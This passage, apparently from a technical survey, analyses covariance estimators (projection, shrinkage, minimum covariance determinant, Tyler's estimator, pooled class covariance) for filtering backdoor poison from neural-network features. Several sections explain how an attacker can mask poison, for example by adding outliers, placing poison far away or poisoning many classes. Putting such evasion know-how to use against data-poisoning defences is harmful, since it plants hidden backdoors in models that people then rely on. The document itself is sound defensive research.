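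Robust principal component analysis does protect against outliers that push the poisoned direction out of the top k. In the running example with k = 50, suppose the class also contained 14 unrelated outliers, each about 37 units from the mean along its own low-variance direction. These would create 14 directions with more variance than the poisoned one, moving it from 37th place to 51st. Badly corrupted images could cause this by accident, and an attacker could do it on purpose. A robust method would ignore the outliers, but the defender would still need k to be at least 100 to keep the poison.

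Ignoring labels is a weaker protection. *FL-PBM* (2026), a defence for federated learning, projects each client's data onto its ordinary principal directions and describes this as robust to backdoored examples because it does not use class labels. A false label then cannot affect the directions directly, but the directions still depend on the poisoned examples, which contribute to the covariance.

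### Learning the directions on one half of the data

The top directions estimated from a sample partly reflect chance variation in that sample. In the running example, the 500 examples used to estimate the fiftieth direction have a variance of about 2.7 along it, while new examples from the same class would have a variance of only about 1.5. Theorems about robust estimators assume that the clean examples are an independent random sample, which is no longer true after they are projected onto directions estimated from those same examples.

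Sample splitting fixes this for the clean data. The defender divides the class into two halves and projects each half onto the top k directions of the other, so no example influences the directions used to judge it. An attacker who sees the whole dataset can still coordinate the poison across both halves.

Hayase and colleagues consider splitting theoretically correct, but it didn't improve their results either. With 500 examples, it would probably make them worse. The top 50 directions of 250 examples contain a little over 40% of the squared poison shift, compared with about 60% for all 500. The robust estimator would also have only 250 examples in each subspace, or five per dimension.

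### Random directions and rescaled features

In a random projection, the defender draws k directions independently of the data, so an attacker cannot influence them and a small sample cannot distort them. *Unsupervised Outlier Detection using Random Subspace and Subsampling Ensembles* (2024) gives two further reasons to use one. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, random projections approximately preserve the distances between points with high probability. They also make data look more normal, because each new coordinate is a sum of many old ones. This would help with the heavy tails that limit k in SPECTRE.

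A poison filter needs the poison shift to be large compared with the clean variation, and preserving distances does not guarantee this. A random direction mixes all 2,048 principal directions, and the variance from the largest ones obscures the poison shift. In the running example, a random projection to 50 dimensions reduces the shift from 6 clean standard deviations to about 1.8, even if the defender knows the projected clean covariance exactly. Projecting onto the true top 50 directions of the class would keep the shift at 6.

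Several outlier detectors use random projections in other ways. *Deep Random Projection Outlyingness for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2021) describes a robust Mahalanobis distance for projected data, measured from the median instead of the mean. *A Compressed PCA Subspace Method for Anomaly Detection in High-Dimensional Data* (2011) applies a random projection, then looks for anomalies with principal component analysis. It assumes normal data whose variances fall off quickly from one principal direction to the next. Both methods still lose signal when a small group is shifted along one low-variance direction.

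Another option is to rescale before projecting. *From Theory to Practice* (2025) describes a filter for poisoned examples in a language model's prompt, where the examples are social media posts about health. The filter divides each feature by its standard deviation before finding the top directions. The rescaling requires only one variance per feature instead of a full covariance matrix, and it prevents features with large scales from dominating the projection.

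How well this rescaling hides the poison depends on how many features the poison is spread over. If the poisoned direction in the running example were a single feature, dividing by the standard deviation of the whole class would reduce its variance from 2.71 to 1, the same as every other feature, and the poison would no longer stand out. Now suppose the same shift of 6 were spread evenly over 100 uncorrelated features with clean variance 1, so that each moved by 0.6. The variance of each feature would rise by less than 2%, so rescaling would hardly change it. The variance along the line joining the two means would still be 2.66 after rescaling, and the poison would remain visible as a correlation among the 100 features.

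## Shrinking the covariance estimate

Unlike projection, which discards most of the 2,048 directions, shrinkage keeps them all. It pulls the estimated variances towards a simple default, which supplies variances for the directions the sample does not cover.

### Mixing the sample covariance with a target

Linear shrinkage replaces the sample covariance S by

(1 − ρ)S + ρT,

where T is a fixed, invertible target matrix and the weight ρ lies between 0 and 1. The usual target is mI, where I is the identity matrix and m is the average of the d estimated variances. This mixture has the same principal directions as S, but each eigenvalue l becomes (1 − ρ)l + ρm. Large eigenvalues shrink, small ones grow, and zeros become ρm, so the matrix has an inverse.

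In the running example the clean variances add up to 820, which makes m about 0.40. With ρ = 0.3, each of the 1,549 directions in which S is zero gets a variance of 0.12.

Ledoit and Wolf (2004), in *A well-conditioned estimator for large-dimensional covariance matrices*, explain why shrinking S can reduce its error as well as make it invertible. The eigenvalues of S are more spread out around their average than those of the true covariance matrix, and Ledoit and Wolf prove that the extra spread equals the expected squared error of S.

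### Choosing the weight from the data

Ledoit and Wolf look for the ρ that minimises the expected squared Frobenius error in the original units, meaning the sum of squared errors over all entries. The answer is

ρ = β² / (α² + β²),

where β² is the expected squared error of S and α² is the squared distance between Σ and the target. For the running example β² is about 1,380 and α² about 16,100, so the best weight is 0.08.

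Both quantities depend on the unknown Σ. The estimate of β² comes from how much the matrices xᵢxᵢᵀ of the single examples, after centring, vary around their average S. Dividing it by the squared distance between S and its own target gives the estimated weight:

ρ̂ = (‖x₁x₁ᵀ − S‖² + … + ‖xₙxₙᵀ − S‖²) / (n²·‖S − mI‖²).

Ledoit and Wolf prove that an estimated weight adds no error over the optimal weight in the limit as n and d grow together with d/n bounded. The proof does not assume normal data. In their simulations, this limiting result was already a good approximation with 20 examples and 20 variables.

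S is a poor estimate for whitening, even though the optimal weight is only 0.08. The weight is small because absolute error comes mostly from the directions with large variance, where S is fairly accurate in relative terms. But whitening also divides by the small variances. In the running example, standard random-matrix formulas give the clean data an average variance of about 0.15 in the directions where S is zero, and shrinking with the optimal weight raises the estimate there to only 0.03.

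In *Shrinkage Algorithms for MMSE Covariance Estimation*, Chen, Wiesel and colleagues (2009) give two refinements that assume normal data. The first averages the Ledoit–Wolf estimate over all samples that share the same S, and they prove that its expected error is never larger than that of the Ledoit–Wolf estimate. The second, oracle-approximating shrinkage, starts from the formula for the best weight under normality. It replaces Σ with the current estimate, computes a new weight and a new estimate, and repeats. They prove that the iteration converges and give its limit in closed form, but the evidence that it beats the other methods at small n comes from simulations. With 500 examples, the choice of formula hardly matters, since all three give about 0.08 in the running example.

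Nonlinear shrinkage keeps the principal directions of S but adjusts each eigenvalue separately instead of applying a single weight to all of them. It aims for the true variance along each estimated direction. In the running example, it could assign the missing directions a variance of 0.15 without also lowering the largest eigenvalues. According to Ledoit and Wolf's *Nonlinear shrinkage estimation of large-dimensional covariance matrices* (2012), it at least matches linear shrinkage in large samples and often does much better. That version required more examples than dimensions, and *Spectrum Estimation* (2014) extended it to cases with fewer examples than dimensions.

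### From Mahalanobis towards Euclidean distance

Suppose for now that the defender knows Σ and shrinks it anyway. The squared length of a whitened example is then a sum over the principal directions, in which the squared coordinate along direction j is divided by

(1 − ρ)λⱼ + ρm.

At ρ = 0 the sum is the squared Mahalanobis distance. At ρ = 1 the divisor is m in every direction, so the sum is the squared Euclidean distance divided by m. The table shows how much a shift of 6 clean standard deviations adds to the score for different clean variances along the direction of the shift.

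| Clean variance along the shift | ρ = 0 (Mahalanobis) | ρ = 0.08 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 1 (Euclidean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (top direction) | 36 | 39 | 51 | 8,989 |
| 1 (hundredth direction) | 36 | 38 | 44 | 90 |
| 0.1 | 36 | 29 | 19 | 9 |
| 0.049 (last direction) | 36 | 23 | 11 | 4 |

Without shrinkage, a shift with a squared length of 3.6 in the original units, along a direction of variance 0.1, contributes 3.6 / 0.1 = 36. Shrinkage with ρ = 0.3 raises the divisor to 0.07 + 0.12 = 0.19, so the shift contributes about 19. Shifts along directions with more than the average variance of 0.40 contribute more after shrinkage, because their divisors decrease.

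The loss is smaller than the fall from 36 to 19 suggests, because shrinkage also reduces the clean variation in the many low-variance directions, which lowers the standard deviation of a clean example's score from 64 to 43. Poison in the direction of variance 0.1 therefore stands out by 0.44 standard deviations instead of 0.56, and poison in the hundredth direction by 1.02. For squared length, moderate shrinkage helps against the poison in the running example, but one standard deviation is still far too little to separate poison from clean examples.

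In this idealised setting, shrinkage only harms the top-direction score. After whitening with ρ = 0.3, the clean data have a variance of up to 1.43 along the top directions and much less along the last ones. A shift of 6 still multiplies the variance along its own direction by 2.71, but that direction then has the largest variance only if its clean variance before whitening is above about 0.1. Roughly a thousand of the 2,048 directions fall below this threshold, so poison in them no longer produces the largest variance. With ρ = 0.08, it would do so in all 2,048.

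### Poison in a shrunk estimate

The defender does not know Σ and has to shrink an estimate of it. Shrinkage cures the singularity of S but not its contamination.

For the top-direction score, whitening by the shrunk S is useless. If the whole class has variance l along one of its principal directions, whitening changes this to

l / ((1 − ρ)l + ρm),

which increases with l. The order of the directions stays the same for any ρ below 1, so the top direction after whitening is the top direction before it. The defender is back to the filter of Tran and colleagues, which ranks the poisoned direction of the running example 37th.

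Squared length still suffers from masking. Without shrinkage, the mean of 25 poisoned examples has a squared distance of at most 19 from the class mean. With shrinkage, the limit is 19/(1 − ρ), which is 27 at ρ = 0.3. Both limits hold however far away the attacker puts the group.

Poison can also affect ρ and the target. The 25 poison examples in the running example are too close to the clean data to change either by much. If the attacker moved them 1,000 units away, the Ledoit–Wolf weight ρ would fall from 0.08 to 0.03, because S would appear to have strong structure. But the average variance m would rise from 0.40 to about 24. Shrinkage would then add ρm = 0.8 to every direction, up from 0.03, which is more than the clean data contribute in about 1,900 of the 2,048 directions. Distances in those directions would be close to Euclidean.

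Ledoit and Wolf's theory assumes independent draws from one distribution. If each draw has the same independent chance of being poisoned, their guarantee still holds, but it applies to the covariance of the clean and poisoned data combined, and the filter needs the covariance of the clean data alone.

### The minimum covariance determinant

One way to combine shrinkage with robustness starts from the minimum covariance determinant, the estimator used to find the unusual wines. It keeps the h examples whose covariance has the smallest determinant. The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, so it is small when the examples fill little volume and grows when they include a distant group of outliers.

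Checking every subset is infeasible for 500 examples, so the standard algorithm improves a subset by concentration steps. Each step computes the mean and covariance of the current subset, finds the Mahalanobis distances of all n examples, and takes the h examples with the smallest distances as the new subset. The determinant of the covariance never increases, but Hubert and colleagues point out that the steps may end in a local minimum, so the algorithm tries many starting subsets.

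The exact estimator has a proven breakdown value, the smallest share of examples that an adversary must replace to make the estimate useless. With 500 examples in 50 dimensions and h = 375, it is 25%. Below that share, the error is bounded but can still be large. Discarding examples also wastes clean data. In ten dimensions with h at half the sample, the estimated variances are only about a fifth as efficient as the ordinary ones when there are no added outliers.

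If d is at least h, every subset has determinant zero and the search has nothing to minimise. Boudt, Rousseeuw and colleagues (2018), in *The Minimum Regularized Covariance Determinant estimator*, remove this limit by shrinking the covariance of each subset. Their method works as follows:

1. Standardise each feature by its median and a robust measure of its spread.
2. Compute six robust starting estimates, and for each take the h examples with the smallest Mahalanobis distances.
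3. For each starting subset H, form K(H) = ρT + (1 − ρ)c·S(H), where S(H) is the subset's covariance and c corrects for the trimming. The default target T is the identity.
4. Find the smallest ρ for which the condition number of K(H) is at most a cap, by default 50. Combine the six values into one ρ, using the largest if it is no more than 0.1 and otherwise the median or 0.1, whichever is greater.
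5. Apply concentration steps with distances based on K(H) until the subset stops changing, and keep the subset for which K(H) has the smallest determinant.

Boudt and colleagues prove that these concentration steps never increase the determinant of K(H), and that no number of outliers can push an eigenvalue of the estimate to zero when ρ is positive. The target alone ensures the second result, so it would hold without trimming. The evidence for the rest of the method's robustness comes from simulations. Schreurs, Vranckx and colleagues (2021) state in *Outlier detection in non-elliptical data by kernel MRCD* that one can no longer formally prove a breakdown value for the fast algorithms, with or without regularisation.

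### What the simulations tested

Boudt and colleagues generated 500 normally distributed datasets for each setting and replaced up to 40% of the examples with outliers along the direction of least variance. The table gives results for 200 examples with 400 features and outliers at a distance of 50. The error is the mean squared error per entry of the covariance matrix, and the average ρ is in brackets.

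| Estimator | No outliers | 20% outliers | 40% outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledoit–Wolf | 0.0007 | 2.98 | 14.7 |
| Regularised determinant, h = 100% of n | 0.0039 (0.12) | 0.164 (0.85) | 0.958 (0.81) |
| Regularised determinant, h = 75% of n | 0.0053 (0.14) | 0.0062 (0.07) | 0.578 (0.63) |
| Regularised determinant, h = 50% of n | 0.0083 (0.18) | 0.0097 (0.10) | 0.0106 (0.04) |

Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage is the most accurate on clean data but fails as soon as there are outliers. The robust estimator works as long as its subset size h is no larger than the number of clean examples. Once outliers enter the subset, they raise the largest eigenvalue of its covariance, and the cap on the condition number forces a larger shrinkage weight ρ.

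The outliers in this test are much easier to find than the poison in the running example. All features have variance one, so the variance along the chosen direction is at most one and the outliers are at least 50 clean standard deviations away. A clean example has a length of about 20, so Euclidean distance alone would expose the outliers. In the running example, the poison shift is 6 and a clean example has a length of about 29.

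The robust estimator's advantage also nearly disappears for the inverse, which whitening uses. With 20% outliers and h at 75%, the mean squared error per entry of the inverse was 0.061 for the robust estimator and 0.064 for Ledoit–Wolf. Averaging over 160,000 entries may obscure a large difference in the one direction that matters, but this result gives no reason to expect the robust estimator to whiten much better.

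A result on real data is more encouraging. Six of 39 gasoline samples, each measured at 226 wavelengths, contain added ethanol. Boudt and colleagues computed the estimate for a range of subset sizes h, saw a jump when h reached 34, and chose h = 33. The robust distances then identified all six samples.

### The regularised determinant on the running example

The default cap of 50 is severe for features like those in the running example, whose true condition number is 2,048. If the principal directions are spread over many features, so that every feature has a variance of about 0.40, the largest standardised eigenvalue is around 250 and the smallest is zero. The cap then requires ρ to be about 0.84. Even if the subset contained no poison, about six clean directions would have more variance after whitening than the poisoned direction. With a cap of 1,000, ρ would be about 0.2 and the poisoned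 direction would have the most variance, ignoring sampling error.

Sampling error causes a second problem in the concentration steps. A subset of 375 examples spans 374 dimensions. The examples left out of it extend into the other 1,674, where K(H) has only the small variance from the target. With ρ = 0.84, random-matrix formulas give clean examples an average squared distance of about 810 inside the subset and 1,250 outside it. A smaller ρ widens this gap. The poison shift adds about 80 to the score of a left-out example. For almost any subset, the first step would therefore select the same examples again, whether or not they included poison. The six starting estimates would almost entirely determine how much poison the method excludes. The final distances have the same defect, so a filter that used them would delete clean examples outside the subset before any poison inside it.

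The search is computationally feasible here. Schreurs and colleagues prove that it can use an n-by-n table of inner products instead of the d-by-d covariance, which reduces the matrices from 2,048 rows to at most 500. Their version also allows other measures of similarity, for use when the clean data do not form an ellipsoid.

### Tyler's estimator and distant examples

Tyler's estimator keeps every example but gives distant ones less weight. For data centred at zero, it is the matrix Γ that solves

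Γ = (d/n) · [x₁x₁ᵀ/(x₁ᵀΓ⁻¹x₁) + … + xₙxₙᵀ/(xₙᵀΓ⁻¹xₙ)].

The equation divides each example by its own squared Mahalanobis distance, so moving an outlier farther out in the same direction does not change the estimate. It determines Γ only up to an overall scale, which does not affect the ranking of the examples. For data from a continuous distribution, a solution requires more examples than dimensions.

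The regularised form multiplies the right-hand side by 1/(1 + a) and adds a/(1 + a) times a target, where a sets the strength of the shrinkage. *Regularized Tyler's Scatter Estimator* (Sun, Babu and Palomar, 2014) proves that for continuous data this has a unique solution exactly when n is larger than d/(1 + a). With 500 examples and 2,048 features, a has to exceed 3.1, so the target gets more than 75% of the weight. *Regularized M-estimators of scatter matrix* (2014) also proves existence and uniqueness, and derives the value of a that would minimise the error if the true matrix were known.

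These theorems give conditions under which the estimate exists and guarantee that an algorithm finds it. They do not bound its error when an ε share of the data is poisoned. The evidence that it is accurate with few examples comes from simulations.

Down-weighting by distance gives little protection against poison that is close to the clean data. In the running example, a clean point has a squared distance of about 2,048 under the true Σ and a poisoned point about 2,084, so the poisoned point keeps 98% of a clean point's weight. In 50 dimensions, the distances would be 50 and 86, and the poisoned point would keep 58%. Poison at 1,000 standard deviations, which is the easy case, would have almost no weight.

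A tight group of poisoned examples can also make the estimator fail. The full condition of Sun and colleagues limits the share of examples in any subspace, and the limit for a line through the centre is (1 + a)/d. If the 25 poisoned examples were identical, they would put 5% of the class on one line. To meet the condition, the target would then need more than 60% of the weight in 50 dimensions and more than 99% in 2,048 dimensions. Real poisoned examples have some scatter, so they do not break the condition exactly.

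### Results that depend on the coordinates

The minimum covariance determinant and Tyler's original estimator are affine equivariant. If the defender applies an invertible linear map A to all the features, the estimate changes from Σ̂ to AΣ̂Aᵀ (up to scale for Tyler's estimator), and the ranking by Mahalanobis distance stays the same.

Shrinkage towards the identity makes the scores depend on the choice of coordinates, since a matrix that is the identity in one set of coordinates may not be the identity in another. Multiplying a hidden feature by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves a network's predictions unchanged, but it changes the average variance m and therefore the score of every example. Rotating the features still has no effect when the target is mI. The regularised determinant method standardises the features first, so rescaling a single feature does not change its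 result, but a rotation can.

This loss is unavoidable when there are more dimensions than examples. If d is at least n − 1 and the examples are in general position, then for any two examples, some invertible affine map swaps them and leaves the others in place. A score that is unaffected by such maps and by the order of the examples must therefore be the same for both, and so for the whole class. Any method that ranks the 500 examples in all 2,048 dimensions must depend on the given coordinates.

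The proof that bounds the relative spectral error of Chen, Gao and Ren's depth estimator does not apply to a shrunk estimate, because it relies on affine equivariance, which a shrunk estimate lacks. The relative error of a shrunk estimate depends on how well the shrinkage target fits the small variances, which a defender with 500 examples cannot check.

### Shrinkage on deep features

Recent work routinely uses shrinkage to whiten the hidden features of neural networks, though not to find poison. In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) trained simple linear classifiers on such features. A spurious correlation is a real but misleading pattern in the data, such as waterbirds mostly appearing in front of water. Whitening the features before training raised accuracy on the lowest-accuracy group of bird pictures by 13.5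 percentage points.

They used nonlinear shrinkage throughout and compared it with ordinary whitening in an appendix. On synthetic data with 1,000 examples, ordinary whitening did badly when there were also 1,000 noise features, because S is then nearly singular and its inverse strongly amplifies directions that contain only noise. On the two image benchmarks, nonlinear shrinkage was better on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. The bird dataset has 4,795 training images and a ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so these benchmarks do not test the case where a class has fewer examples than features.

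The study supports shrinkage as a cure for scarcity and has no bearing on contamination, because nobody planted examples in the data.

Several other methods shrink covariances because they have few examples per class. *Diversity Covariance-Aware Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models* (2025) shrinks each class's covariance to make it invertible, and classifies images by Mahalanobis distance. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) studies a detector for requests that a chatbot was not built to handle. The detector did poorly with five examples per class and a covariance estimated from 60 data points, so the paper proposes two corrections, Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage and a fixed weight.

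With very few examples, the estimated weight becomes unreliable. *Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling* (2026), which classifies texts by their language-model features, avoids shrinking each class separately because that method degenerates at two examples per class. The Ledoit–Wolf formula shows how this can happen. Two examples deviate from their mean by equal and opposite amounts, so both matrices xᵢxᵢᵀ equal their average. The estimated error of S is therefore zero, which makes ρ zero, and the formula returns the singular matrix S unchanged.

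That paper instead shrinks a covariance shared by all classes. *MM++* (2026), a detector of unfamiliar inputs, and *DEFTS* (2026), a few-shot image classifier, do the same. *MM++* applies Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage at several layers of a network. Even the shared estimate can be highly unstable at two examples per class, and *DEFTS* adds a factor that inflates the estimated variances. All of these methods treat their training examples as clean.

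## Pooling classes and using low effective rank

Shrinkage towards the identity assigns an arbitrary default variance to the directions that 500 examples do not cover. The other classes in the dataset may provide a better default, because the same network produced their feature vectors. If the feature vectors of deer and trucks vary around their own class means in roughly the same way, the defender can estimate that variation from all classes together.

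### One covariance for every class

Pooling subtracts from each feature vector an estimate of its own class's mean and combines the residuals of all classes. With N examples in total, and m(x) for the estimated mean of the class that x belongs to, the pooled covariance P is the average of

(x − m(x))(x − m(x))ᵀ

over all N examples. A robust version estimates each class mean robustly and runs a robust covariance estimator on the residuals instead of averaging.

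Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, used the ordinary version to recognise inputs unlike anything in the training data. Their detector measures the Mahalanobis distance under P from a new input to every class mean, and rejects the input if the smallest distance is large. They justify the shared covariance by showing that if every class is normal, with its own mean and a common covariance, the class probabilities have the same form as those from a softmax layer, the usual last layer of a classifier. With a threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-100 images, the detector rejected 90.9% of photographs from a different dataset, compared with 45.6% for the best earlier method. Recent detectors such as *MahaVar* (2026) still pool the covariance in this way.

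The detector needs no separate clean data, but it treats the whole labelled training set as clean. Lee and colleagues report that it worked well when some training labels were random. This is weak evidence that it would work on poisoned data, since randomly mislabelled images do not form a coordinated group.

### What pooling gains

Suppose the class in the running example is one of 100 classes, each with 500 examples and the same clean covariance. The attacker has poisoned only this class. The table compares the class alone with the pooled residuals.

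| | One class | 100 classes pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 500 | 50,000 |
| Share of poison | 5% | 0.05% |
| Relative spectral error on clean data, 50 dimensions | 0.73 | 0.06 |
| Relative spectral error on clean data, 2,048 dimensions | no inverse | 0.45 |

The share of poison is now far below 1/√d (2.2% for 2,048 features), so the estimators for rare poison become usable, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

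Pooling also weakens masking, even without a robust estimator. The poison raises its own class's variance along the hundredth direction from 1 to 2.71, but raises the pooled variance only to 1.017, so the class's variance along that direction is still 2.66 after whitening by P. Moving the poison farther away no longer hides it, because the squared distance between the poisoned mean and the class mean can reach 1,900 with pooling, compared with at most 19 under the class's own covariance.

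A robust estimator is still necessary because one bad example can undo this. A single example in any class, 293 units from its class mean along the hundredth direction, would raise the pooled variance there to 2.71. Whitening would then shrink the poisoned direction's variance to 1.

All these figures concern the covariance estimate. The poisoned class still has only 500 examples to score, so a detection threshold remains even with pooling.

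### A backdoor detector built on shared variation

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, applied pooling to backdoors to counter an attack they had designed, in which the trigger works only on images from one source class. The attacker adds the usual mislabelled images with the trigger, and correctly labelled "cover" images from other classes that also carry the trigger. The network therefore learns to react to the trigger only on images from the source class. The poisoned feature vectors then overlap with the clean ones in a plot of the top two principal directions.

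The detector models each feature vector as a class identity plus a variation, such as lighting or pose, that has the same distribution in every class. It works as follows:

1. Pass a set of clean images through the suspect network and estimate the covariance of the variation, together with the covariance of the class identities, by expectation-maximisation. This procedure alternates between estimating the two components of each image and updating the two covariances.
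2. Split each class of the training set into two groups at random. Estimate the two group means, reassign every example to the nearer mean in Mahalanobis distance, and repeat until the groups stop changing.
3. Compute how much the total squared Mahalanobis distance falls when two means replace one.
4. Flag a class if this reduction is far above the median over all classes.

Tang and colleagues trained 1,376 networks, each with a source-specific backdoor, on a dataset of 43 kinds of traffic sign. At a threshold that caught 95% of the poisoned classes, their detector flagged 0.15% of the clean ones. Activation Clustering, which looks for two clusters in each class without a shared covariance, flagged 77.5% of them.

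The clean set for this comparison had 1,000 images, or about 23 per class. The network has 512 features, so 23 images are far too few to estimate a separate covariance matrix for each class, but all 1,000 are enough for an invertible pooled one. In other tests, the clean set was usually 10% of the dataset, though 0.3% was enough in one experiment. The detector also kept working when up to 17% of the images in each class of the supposedly clean set were poisoned. The experiments showed this tolerance only for particular attacks. The procedure is not a robust estimator, and no theorem limits the damage from the worst possible placement of the poison.

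A defender must estimate the shared covariance by running clean images through the suspect network, because the covariance from another network can be very different. Tang and colleagues trained 100 networks that differed only in their random starting values, and the difference between two networks' covariances was typically about as large as the covariances themselves. This variation also makes the matrix hard for an attacker to guess.

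### How similar class covariances are

Pooling assumes that the classes have the same covariance, but in trained networks they do not. *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (Linderman, Chen and Linderman, 2025) compared the sample covariances of all 1,000 ImageNet classes in the top 128 principal directions of one network. The differences between classes were systematically larger than in simulations where the true covariances were equal.

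Much of the difference between classes is in overall scale. Linderman and colleagues found that a class with more variance than average along one direction tends to have more along nearly all of them. This does little harm to a filter that ranks examples within one class, because multiplying every whitened coordinate by the same number leaves the ranking unchanged. A defender who wants to compare classes can estimate one scale factor per class, and 500 examples are enough for that.

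Differences in shape are more serious. In the running example, if the poisoned class's clean variance is more than 2.71 times the pooled variance in even one of the 2,048 directions, that direction ranks above the poison. A genuine subgroup can cause this. In a dataset of faces, Tang and colleagues saw higher scores for people photographed both as babies and as adults, though these scores stayed well below those of poisoned classes.

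In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) measured the mismatch in three networks. They whitened each class by the pooled covariance and averaged the squared relative error in variance over random directions. The average was 0.26 for a SwinV2 (a typical error of about 51%), 0.24 for a DeiT3 (about 49%) and 0.05 for a ViT (about 22%).

This measure barely detects differences in covariance shape. A random direction in a thousand dimensions mixes all the principal directions, so excess variance in some cancels shortfalls in others. A class with 50% too much variance in half of 1,024 directions and 50% too little in the other half would score only 0.0005. The ViT's low score therefore does not show that its classes share a covariance in the sense whitening requires. *FeCAM* (2023), a method for learning new classes over time, treats classes as differing both in scale and in their variances along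 individual dimensions.

Müller and Hein reduce the mismatch by dividing every feature vector by its length before computing the means and the covariance. The scores of the first two networks fell to 0.12 and 0.15, and the features also became closer to normal. Across 44 networks, the average share of foreign images that the detector wrongly accepted fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. The experiments did not include poison. Normalising would limit how far a single corrupt example can lie from its class mean, but it would also discard any part of a trigger's effect that shows only in the vector's length.

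### Shrinking a class towards the pooled covariance

A compromise is to mix the class's own covariance S with the pooled one:

(1 − ρ)S + ρP.

This is shrinkage with P as the target. Linderman and colleagues derive a version of it from a hierarchical model, in which the covariance of each class is a random draw from a distribution centred on P. For a class with n examples, the expected covariance given the data is, apart from a small term for the uncertain mean,

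(aP + nS) / (a + n),

so ρ = a/(a + n). The number a acts like a count of extra examples from the pooled distribution. The method estimates it from how much the classes differ.

The results were mixed. The table gives the detection score for foreign images that resemble the training data, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| Training data | Examples per class | Features | Pooled covariance | Shrunk class covariance |
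|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 512 | 89.8 | 90.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 500 | 512 | 80.2 | 79.2 |
| ImageNet | about 1,300 | 768 | 79.3 | 70.7 |

The compromise helped only where each class had about ten examples per feature. Linderman and colleagues attribute the poor ImageNet result to overfitting in high dimension. A simpler model, which keeps only the variances along fixed directions and gives each class a scale factor, scored 81.0 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, the closest of the three datasets to the running example, pooling alone did slightly better than the compromise.

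For a poison filter, the compromise is also flawed because S contains the poison. With ρ = 0.5, the whitened variance of the poisoned direction in the running example falls from about 2.7 to 1.5, and it cannot exceed 2 however large the shift is. As with shrinkage towards the identity, mixing in S does not change the order of the directions, so the top-direction score works no better than with P alone. To correct for a real difference in shape, the defender would need a robust estimate of the class's own covariance, and 500 examples are too few for that.

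### Attacks on many classes

Pooling makes the share of poison much smaller only if the attacker leaves most classes alone. With 25 poisoned examples per poisoned class, the share in the pooled data reaches 1/√d, or 2.2%, once 44 of the 100 classes are poisoned. If all 100 are poisoned, the share returns to 5%. If the poison also shifts every class along the same direction, the pooled variance along that direction rises to 2.71, and whitening by the ordinary pooled covariance hides the poison completely.

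Clean data protect the covariance estimate from this, but not the comparison between classes. When the clean set was 1% of the training data, the detector of Tang and colleagues began to miss poisoned classes once the attacker used eight or more triggers, each with its own target class. On the traffic-sign data, that is about 390 images to estimate the covariance of 512 features, so a shortage of clean data may explain some of the misses. A clean set of 18% was enough against attacks on 21 of the 43 classes. If more than half the classes are poisoned, the median used to compare classes comes from poisoned ones.

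Such broad attacks have drawbacks for the attacker. When an attack targeted more than half of the ImageNet classes, the network's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 71.1%, and the attack's success rate fell from 99.3% to 58.4%.

### The mean of the poisoned class

In the running example, the ordinary class mean is only 0.3 clean standard deviations from the clean mean, which hardly matters. But if the attacker moved the 25 examples 1,000 standard deviations away, the class mean would move by 50 standard deviations. Subtracting it would also displace the residuals of all 475 clean examples. The pooled data would then contain 500 misplaced residuals (1%) instead of 25 (0.05%).

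A robust mean avoids most of this, but without whitening it could still be off by about 10 clean standard deviations. The defender can avoid the problem by randomly pairing the examples within each class and taking their differences, as with the 2016 filter. The 100 classes give 25,000 differences, of which at most 25 (0.1%) involve poison. The defender can estimate the pooled covariance from these, use it to whiten the suspect class, and then estimate that class's mean. With accurate whitening, poison can move a robust mean by about √ε, or 0.22 clean standard deviations, in any direction, ignoring constant factors.

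### Bounds that depend on effective rank

Another line of work doesn't need other classes, because it uses the fact that a few directions often contain most of the variance. The effective rank r is the sum of all variances divided by the largest one. In the running example, it is 820/100 = 8.2, although there are 2,048 features.

Abdalla and Zhivotovskiy (2023), in *Covariance Estimation*, prove a robust bound in which r replaces the dimension. The clean data must have mean zero, and their fourth moment along every direction must be at most a constant times the squared variance there. If n is at least a constant times r, then up to constants and a term for the probability of failure, the absolute spectral error is at most

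‖Σ‖ · (√(r/n) + √ε),

where ‖Σ‖ is the largest clean variance over all directions. For data with tails no heavier than normal, ε log(1/ε) replaces √ε. They also prove that no estimator can improve on these rates by more than a constant factor.

For data with only four finite moments, Abdalla and Zhivotovskiy's estimator averages (x·v)² along each direction v, capping every square at a fixed level to limit the influence of any one example. It then picks the matrix that minimizes the largest gap, over all directions, between the matrix's variance and the capped average. But this requires a search over all directions, and they don't address how to compute it.

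*Robust Estimation of Covariance Matrices* (Minsker and Wang, 2022) gives an efficiently computable estimator. It uses the differences between all pairs of examples, so it needs no estimate of the mean. It fits the products of these differences with one common matrix plus a separate correction for each pair. Penalties keep the common matrix close to low rank and most of the corrections at zero. The problem is convex and can be solved by proximal gradient descent, a standard method.

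The efficient estimator has a weaker guarantee. For data with tails no heavier than normal, poison adds an absolute Frobenius error of about

‖Σ‖ · (r + log n) · ε,

while the best possible error is of order ‖Σ‖ε. The extra factor is 14.4 in the running example, which makes the poison term about 72. Adding the error from sampling and from the low-rank approximation gives a total of about 92, with all constants set to one. An estimate of zero for every entry would have an error of 128.

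### Why these bounds do not justify whitening

The bounds control absolute error, and whitening requires small relative error. For the running example, the sampling term of Abdalla and Zhivotovskiy is

100 · √(8.2/500) ≈ 13,

and the poison term for normal data adds 15. The clean variance along the poisoned direction is 1. An estimate of 0.01 or of 13 in that direction would satisfy the bound equally well. The first would stretch the direction tenfold and make clean examples look extreme, and the second would shrink the poisoned direction's variance from 2.71 to 0.2. Only seven of the 2,048 directions have a clean variance above 13.

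Poison escapes notice because the capped averages use the same cap in every direction, and that cap has to be well above 100 to avoid distorting the top direction. A poisoned example six units from the clean mean has a typical square of about 37 along the hundredth direction, far below the cap. The capped average there is about 2.8 instead of 1, an error well within the bound.

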